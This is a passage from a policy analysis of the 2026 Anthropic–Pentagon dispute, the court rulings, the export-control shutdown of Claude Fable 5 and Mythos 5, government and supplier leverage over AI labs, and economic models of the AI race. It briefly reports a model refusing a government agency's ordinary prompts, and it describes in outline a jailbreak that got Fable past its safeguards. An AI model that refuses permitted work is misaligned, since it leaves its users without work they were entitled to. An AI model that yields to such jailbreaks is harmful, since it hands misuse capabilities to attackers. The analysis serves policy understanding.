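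The bans threatened much larger losses. Anthropic estimated that, if the bans stood in full, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even a loss of $2 billion would be twenty times the contract's maximum annual value. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the bans. One partner, which paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

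Most of the feared losses had not clearly happened by August. The government's lawyers cited April and June news reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing, as well as a rise in its valuation. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the bans in March. Her objection is fair for the wider bans, but a second designation, under a different law, stayed in force throughout. Anthropic's growth therefore suggests that it could survive exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems, but not that it could have survived a boycott by every military contractor.

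Anthropic may also have gained from the publicity, but the court record contains no measure of that. The record does show that the company stayed in close contact with several agencies about Mythos and supplied some of this work to national security customers for free.

### The arguments over who should decide

The Pentagon mainly argued that a private supplier should not hold a veto over military operations. The best evidence for this argument is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to one of Anthropic's restrictions. Having to call would be a serious obstacle during a fast-moving attack. Anthropic apparently meant the offer as a concession, since the restriction would otherwise have had no exceptions.

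Michael gave further reasons for the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the bans that the company had no objection to that use.

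Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery, so the government was wrong to warn that the company might shut one down mid-battle. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build flaws into a future model. Any supplier could do that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models in this respect. Its case then depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

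Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, makes a better case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology staying in the contract while keeping control over lawful military uses. If Anthropic had objected to something, Claude would have kept working, but Anthropic could have withheld the next model, and a military that relies on frontier AI needs new models every few months. The obvious protection is to have several suppliers, which the Pentagon was already arranging.

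Amodei defended the restriction on weapons by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic knew its model's failures better than the customer did. He defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that giving up the restrictions would betray its founding purpose.

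The reliability argument gives a supplier a stronger reason to set the rule, because a manufacturer often knows best what its product cannot do. That argument weakens as models improve, however. The argument about rights will last longer, but Anthropic has no special expertise in what the government may do to citizens.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to WFMD. If so, the restrictions would have blocked almost nothing the department wanted to do. But Anthropic and the Pentagon may have meant different things by surveillance. An agency that used Claude to analyse the bulk data Patel described would be acting legally, but could still be doing what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance.

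Many people who accepted the Pentagon's right to stop using Anthropic thought it was wrong to punish the company. The Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* criticises Anthropic for campaigning against policies that the article says didn't exist. It still argues that Anthropic could decide whom to sell to, and that the Pentagon could find another vendor and "quietly move on". Patel, who held much the same view, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in court, as did Ball.

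The government answered that ending the contract would not stop Anthropic's products from reaching military systems through other contractors. This is a real problem when companies in a supply chain build on each other's models. But Michael did not mention it in his memo, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already include ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

### Why the courts disagreed

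Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended all three bans | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
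| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest step | Government expected to appeal | Petition for rehearing, 13 October |

In San Francisco, Lin's March injunction suspended the bans but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching suppliers. In August, she ruled that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier but could not punish one for criticising it.

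The procurement law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read the definition as covering covert acts such as hidden malicious code, but Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. According to CFR, the government had never before publicly designated a company under this law.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. It did not explain why milder measures would fail. Its own rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

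Lin ruled that the bans were unconstitutional retaliation for protected speech. Michael had written in his memo that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought nobody who truly feared sabotage would do this. She also found that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before imposing the bans. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

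The appeals court in Washington deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

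In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit formed the majority that upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

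Katsas's concern has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But that was the wrong version for a government health agency, and the two contested restrictions were contract clauses, which could not shut anything down.

Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. But on retaliation, the two courts looked at much the same events and reached opposite conclusions, probably in large part because they deferred to the Pentagon to different degrees. Lin examined whether the Pentagon's stated reasons were genuine, while the appeals court largely left it to the defence secretary to weigh the risks from a new technology.

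The result also surprised some lawyers. On 2 March, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation political theatre that "will not stick". This prediction was right about one of the two designations. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did groups of former judges and retired officials. The Clearinghouse lists only one outside brief for the Pentagon, by Thayer.

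Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

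The San Francisco case may not be over either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. An earlier appeal against the March injunction had been on hold until the Washington court ruled. If two appeals courts disagree about retaliation, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take up the dispute.

### What the next company to refuse can expect

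If Lin's approach prevails, a lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms will again risk little more than losing the Pentagon as a customer, which would cost it roughly the value of the contract. The lab can explain its refusal in public, and the government must give it notice and a hearing before calling it a security risk.

Under the Washington ruling, a lab that keeps its restrictions stands to lose more, and the loss is harder to predict. The defence secretary can treat those restrictions as grounds to exclude the lab from the department's systems, including through other contractors. The lab could then lose sales to companies that have never objected to its terms. It could still sell to those companies for non-military work, because Lin struck down the wider boycott and the government did not defend it.

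For now, labs have to plan for the Washington ruling because it remains in force. Some labs have more to lose than Anthropic did. The designation also covered Anthropic's "subsidiaries and affiliates", so a similar order against xAI could affect other technology that its owner, SpaceX, sells to the military. The government also has other tools. According to Lawfare, a national security order in June led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide.

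The Washington ruling may also change how labs refuse military work. Thayer's distinction implies that a lab is safer declining such work altogether than accepting it with conditions. A lab that declines never becomes a supplier the Pentagon depends on, but it also gives up any say over how the military uses AI. If more labs decide that setting conditions is too risky, the Pentagon will be left with suppliers that set none.

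### What the refusal changed

No public evidence shows whether the refusal prevented any surveillance or any use of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon says it wanted neither, and its work on classified systems is secret. If it had wanted either, it could have turned to Google by mid-2026. Anthropic did withhold its permission, but that did not guarantee that nobody would use Claude for those purposes.

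Anthropic's refusal did not change the Pentagon's standard terms. Hegseth had issued his "any lawful use" order seven weeks earlier, and the department went on to sign agreements with other companies. None of the three other labs hired in 2025 turned down the work. When OpenAI announced its agreement, it described limits on surveillance and weapons. This suggests that Anthropic's refusal made those limits harder to leave out, though OpenAI may have wanted them anyway.

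Employees of two competing labs, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, though neither company's management joined the refusal. Technology trade associations also backed Anthropic in court, fearing that the government could treat their members the same way.

The public also learned much more about the military's terms for buying AI. Court records now include the January order, the emails between Amodei and Michael, and the Pentagon's weak case for calling Anthropic a saboteur. But the contracts of the companies that replaced Anthropic remain partly secret.

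## Pressure on labs from governments, chip makers and cloud companies

A lab depends on other companies for chips, computing power and investment, and on governments for permission to export and build. Anyone who controls one of these can put pressure on the lab, even if many labs compete with each other.

### What suppliers can withhold

A cloud company can cut off computing power that a lab is already using, which would affect the lab immediately. It can also stop reselling the lab's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude, for example. But a lab that rents from several cloud companies can move some of its work to the others.

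A chip designer such as Nvidia is harder to replace, but its refusal to sell would take longer to hurt a lab. It cannot take back chips it has delivered, so the lab would feel the refusal mainly when it needed more computing for its next model. TSMC and ASML are even harder to replace, but they don't sell to labs. If either stopped supplying its customers, nearly every lab would suffer, whatever its policies.

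A supplier that also competes with its customer has a motive to cut that customer off. Akimitsu calls this foreclosure, the economists' term for denying rivals access to a bottleneck input. Suppose a cloud company earns $2 billion a year by renting computing to a lab, and its own AI model would earn $3 billion more a year if that lab disappeared. Cutting the lab off gains the company $1 billion if the lab cannot find other computing, and loses it $2 billion if the lab can. This is profitable on average only if the chance that the lab finds no replacement is above two-thirds. Labs can choose from several large clouds, so they are fairly safe from foreclosure as long as those clouds have spare capacity. Amazon and Google have a further reason not to cut Anthropic off, because they own part of it.

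A supplier could use the same power to enforce rules on AI use, for example by selling only to labs that forbid mass surveillance. No chip maker or cloud company is publicly known to have cut off a frontier lab for such a reason. Cloud companies have enforced rules on other customers, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler over posts that encouraged violence, and Parler was offline for about a month until it found another host. A cloud company's refusal therefore has less effect when the customer can switch to another provider, much as a lab's refusal has less effect when the customer can switch to another lab.

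### Customer checks by cloud companies

Some proposals would require cloud companies to identify the customers who rent their computing power, as banks must identify their account holders. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of details such as each customer's address, source of payment and internet addresses. The companies would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

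*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks on customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power. The government would raise or lower that threshold as technology changed, and cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. Officials could then suspend a customer's access at any time, which they cannot do with a chip someone has already bought.

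These checks would reveal who is training a large model, but not how people use it afterwards. They would be most useful against customers who hide their identity, such as a company that rents computing power through an intermediary to avoid export controls. The leading labs are already known, so in their case the checks would mainly give the government another way to cut off their access to computing power.

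### Procurement and the Defense Production Act

A government can set conditions on what it buys without a special law. In January 2026, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. A lab can avoid such terms by turning down the contract and its revenue.

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the government compel unwilling companies to sell to it. Title I lets the president give government orders priority over others, require a company to accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on conditions the president chooses. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper in the 1950s. It used Title I powers again for medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have rarely tested them.

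Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic could have meant either of two demands. One was for the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. The Pentagon could argue that this was the same product on new terms, while Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

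The Pentagon might instead have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to refuse less. Retraining looks much more like making a new product, which the act does not clearly require. It also raises an unsettled free speech question, because a court might treat a lab's training choices as editorial decisions. In a similar dispute over a locked iPhone, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help the government, but the government was relying on an older and weaker law.

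The president must also find that the material is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs "cannot otherwise be met" without seriously disrupting civilian supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That finding is hard to defend when three other labs offer similar models.

The threat can work even if the order would fail in court. Refusing an order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects that a lab would comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. Anthropic never had to do this because, according to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat when it chose the supply chain risk designation.

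Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* describes a short extension, which has since become law. A House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the act for five years but limit these powers to declared emergencies and disasters. A contract dispute alone would no longer be enough to invoke them, though a president could declare an emergency.

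### The June 2026 shutdown of Fable and Mythos

Export controls gave the government a faster way to act. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for labs to show their models to the government up to 30 days before release.

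Amazon called administration officials on the night of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat.

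Anthropic did not withdraw the two models. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including people in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

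Officials gave several reasons:

- David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports this as the government's case.
- A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
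- An official told Axios that the government left other companies' models alone because none was more capable than Mythos.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow, essentially a request for the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases, because nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

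Later tests supported Anthropic's account of this jailbreak. In one case Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it had shared Amazon's report, also told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

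The government's broader worry was more reasonable. If someone found a wider jailbreak, Fable might give the public abilities that Anthropic had meant to keep for Mythos's partners. Amazon's report did not show such a jailbreak, so the order was a precaution against one that nobody had yet found.

### Effects and conditions

The order affected far more people than the foreigners it named. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that software that called either model automatically could stop working, even if all their staff were American. They could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available, but some would first have to test it or check what they had promised customers. CEPA argued that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

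Foreign employees at Anthropic could not use the company's best models. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a ban might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let a set of trusted American organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, use Mythos again. It also exempted those organisations' foreign staff and Anthropic's own. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

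In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell officials about any malicious use it found, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also listed commitments of its own:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
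- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its intelligence on threats before publishing it.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier labs.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it wrongly stops more harmless coding requests than before. None of the published terms concerned mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so Commerce apparently did not use the shutdown to win the Pentagon's argument. The terms also include no explanation of how Anthropic would keep foreigners out, the stated purpose of the order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what had satisfied officials on that point.

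### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if an export might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. In the letter, Commerce applied the second provision to every foreign person in the world.

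American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign employee a model's parameters would probably count. But an ordinary user who queries the model over the internet never sees its parameters. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

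The government has two possible replies. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon. Commerce could also argue that access amounts to a transfer, because a rival can distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments weak. The letter controlled the models and not particular answers. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country does not cover finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from them.

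In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power. A company with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether it had the power.

Export controls also have a practical limit, since they cannot retrieve open-weight models that people abroad have already copied.

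### Permits, antitrust and pressure on a lab's backers

Data centres need land, electricity and often permission to run their own generators. In the United States, local and state authorities make many of these decisions, and they generally have to justify a refusal on grounds such as noise, water use or pollution. A refusal would take a long time to hurt a lab, because it blocks a future site but leaves existing ones running. A company can also build elsewhere, though Akimitsu notes that the grid cannot connect new supply quickly.

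Antitrust law lets the government block mergers that may substantially reduce competition and sue companies that abuse a monopoly. It generally leaves companies free to choose their customers, so a lab with several strong competitors can refuse to sell to the Pentagon without breaking the law. Cases also take years. Antitrust is better suited to foreclosure, in which a company cuts off its rivals' access to supplies or customers, and the Federal Trade Commission has studied how partnerships between labs and cloud companies affect access to computing. Akimitsu argues that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated layers of the supply chain, because the companies there are abroad or controlled by foreign states.

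Officials can also pressure the companies that supply or finance a lab. Hegseth's contractor boycott, which had no basis in law, would have put this kind of pressure on Amazon and Google. The law also limits informal pressure. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in National Rifle Association v. Vullo that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone for their speech. A lab would still have to prove coercion, which is difficult if the only contact was a private phone call.

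Suppliers can also pass information to the government. In June, Amazon's report to officials led to a shutdown without Amazon having to threaten Anthropic's computing supply. It is unclear why Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, would do this. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security.

### How the number of suppliers changes the government's options

Suppose the best model is worth $10 billion a year to the government and the second-best, from another lab, is worth $9 billion. Excluding the leading lab costs the government $1 billion a year. Forcing that lab to supply its model gains the government at most $1 billion a year, because the government could otherwise use the second-best model. If no other lab has a usable model, both figures rise to $10 billion. The government therefore loses little by punishing one of several equal labs and gains little by seizing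 it, but it would lose far more by punishing a sole supplier and has a stronger reason to compel that lab to supply its model, or even to nationalise it.

The events of 2026 roughly fit this pattern. The Pentagon had other labs to turn to, and it blacklisted Anthropic instead of compelling it. In June, the first users to regain access to Mythos were organisations that needed it for security work, where substitutes were poorest.

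At a chokepoint, one government order can affect every lab. Suppose the government wants five labs to accept a rule, and each has an 80 per cent chance of giving in when pressed separately. If they decide independently, the chance that all five give in is only 33 per cent (0.8⁵). If all five need chips from one company, and that company has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to supply only labs that accept the rule, the government has an 80 per cent chance of reaching them all.

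| Instrument | Several similar labs | One lab far ahead | Chokepoint upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Strong, since the government can buy elsewhere | Weak, since it needs the model | Little use unless it buys much of the input |
| Defense Production Act | Hard to show that needs cannot otherwise be met | Easier to justify and worth more | Could redirect chips or computing away from every lab |
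| Export controls | Cheap to use against one lab | Users lose abilities they cannot replace | Chip controls can affect all labs in a country |
| Permits | Delay one lab while others build | Delay the leader's next model | Limits on the power grid slow every lab in the area |
| Antitrust | Few grounds for action | Stronger grounds if the lab abuses its position | Weak against foreign suppliers |
| Pressure on backers | Other labs' backers may step in | Backers have more to lose by leaving | One supplier's decision can affect every lab |

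Some chokepoints are more useful to Washington than others. Nvidia is American and could refuse to sell chips to a particular lab. ASML and TSMC are subject first to the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML is too far upstream to single out a lab. Foreign governments can also use their own chokepoints, as China did when it stopped gallium exports to the United States.

A government also has to consider how buyers will respond. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls push customers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives, even inferior ones. Each use of a chokepoint can therefore weaken it, though replacing an advanced chip factory takes far longer than replacing a model.

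### Democratic control and selective use

Many people would welcome these powers. Voters can remove a government but not a lab's executives, and a model that helps criminals attack hospitals harms people who never agreed to the lab's terms. Officials may also know about threats that they cannot disclose. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the June order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and rejects the idea that it was a deliberate weapon against Europe. Days before the order, Amodei himself had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks.

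Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism, and critics thought the June order had none. It applied only to Anthropic, which was suing the government at the time, and Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* supports government oversight of AI but calls export control the "least answerable instrument" available. Kessler confirmed that the letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which would have reviewed a licence application. In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

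The evidence that officials singled out Anthropic is mixed. In late June they also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, which suggests that they were worried about powerful models in general. But OpenAI received its request before a wide release, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model already in use. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a lab that refused. The voluntary scheme is less voluntary than it looks, since Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out.

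Selective use could also weaken a lab's private rules without any official mentioning them. A lab that expects trouble over its next release has a reason to avoid arguing with the Pentagon about surveillance.

Published rules would reduce that risk while keeping the government's power to act. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could set technical thresholds for dangerous models and apply them to every developer. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard way to assess risks and for proportionate remedies. Under that approach, the government might have given Anthropic a deadline in June to block Amazon's technique while Fable stayed available.

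## What competition does to a lab's own safety commitments

Competition can push a lab to weaken its safeguards. If a lab spends three extra months testing a model, a rival may win its customers in the meantime. But rivals may also copy a careful lab's safeguards. Labs have done both since 2023, and which they do seems to depend largely on how much the safeguard costs.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

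*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions make no difference.

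A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities run from 0 to 1 but a small one if they run from 0 to 10.

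Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth se to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gains e. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives:

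s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions (s = 1). With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams also take full precautions. Three teams choose s = 2/3, which makes the chance of disaster about 33 per cent, and five teams choose s = 0.4, which raises it to 60 per cent.

The model has two other versions. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take more risk. If every team knows every capability, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses s = Δ/e. In both versions s again cannot exceed 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

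| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that it also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to drop precautions.

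Extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These results depend on three strong assumptions. The first is that precautions only slow a team down and never win it customers. The second is that only the winner can cause a disaster, although in practice any frontier lab's model could. The third is that teams choose their safety level once, so they cannot respond when a rival cuts corners or slows down.

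### Newer models of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which every lab can add to the danger. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ends every lab's profits.

A lab in this model will accept one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by enough. (Cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole race.) For N equal labs, the reduction has to be at least:

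Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term includes N because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard. With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the two terms are 0.75 and 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent in total. If one rule slowed all three labs equally, no lab's odds of winning would change, and a reduction of 0.25 per cent would justify the delay.

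Adding labs makes each one race harder. The required reduction is 5 per cent a month with two labs and 10.6 per cent with four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. If each new lab adds a fixed amount of danger, instead of sharing a fixed total, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case that Gan calculated.

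The percentages are illustrative, because the 75 per cent for three labs is an input from a forecasting group's worked example. If that input were 25 per cent, the gap between racing and a common rule would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even when they expect success to leave them worse off. But adding a cautious public developer can improve matters, so the effect of an extra competitor depends on how it behaves.

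The most important qualification is that labs can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they pace themselves, and a leader eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

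A simplified case shows why a high risk can restrain firms that care only about profit. Suppose that racing together raises both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and that safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm. If both firms move only as fast as safety research, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year without risk. If racing carries a constant hazard above 5 per cent a year, both firms do better by keeping to that slower pace than by racing.

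In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder, the opposite of the 2013 result about information. If firms can hide a new AI model for several months, either can build a large lead before the other responds. The 2013 result fits a race that ends before anyone can react. Today's labs release several models a year and watch each other closely, so the newer result probably describes them better, although they can still hide models they use only internally.

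However, being able to see a rival stop doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm learns of the other's decision after a delay. Faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. If the firms doubt that their rival is rational, they may never stop. The paper opens with a real example from Davos in January 2026, where Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

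### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped that competition could also improve safety. It published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, partly to encourage other labs to adopt similar policies. The company calls this a "race to the top".

Customers could drive such a race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a lab's AI and pay some of the cost when the AI goes wrong. These companies therefore want safer AI, and competition among them generally leads to more investment in safety. But the paper's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and most victims of a catastrophe would not be the lab's customers.

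A lab is also more likely to copy a cheap safeguard than an expensive one. Suppose a filter against requests for help with biological weapons costs $50 million a year, and a lab without one would lose $100 million in sales to cautious businesses. That lab has a financial reason to copy its rival's filter. A six-month pause in training might cost $5 billion in sales, and few customers would choose a model because its developer had once paused.

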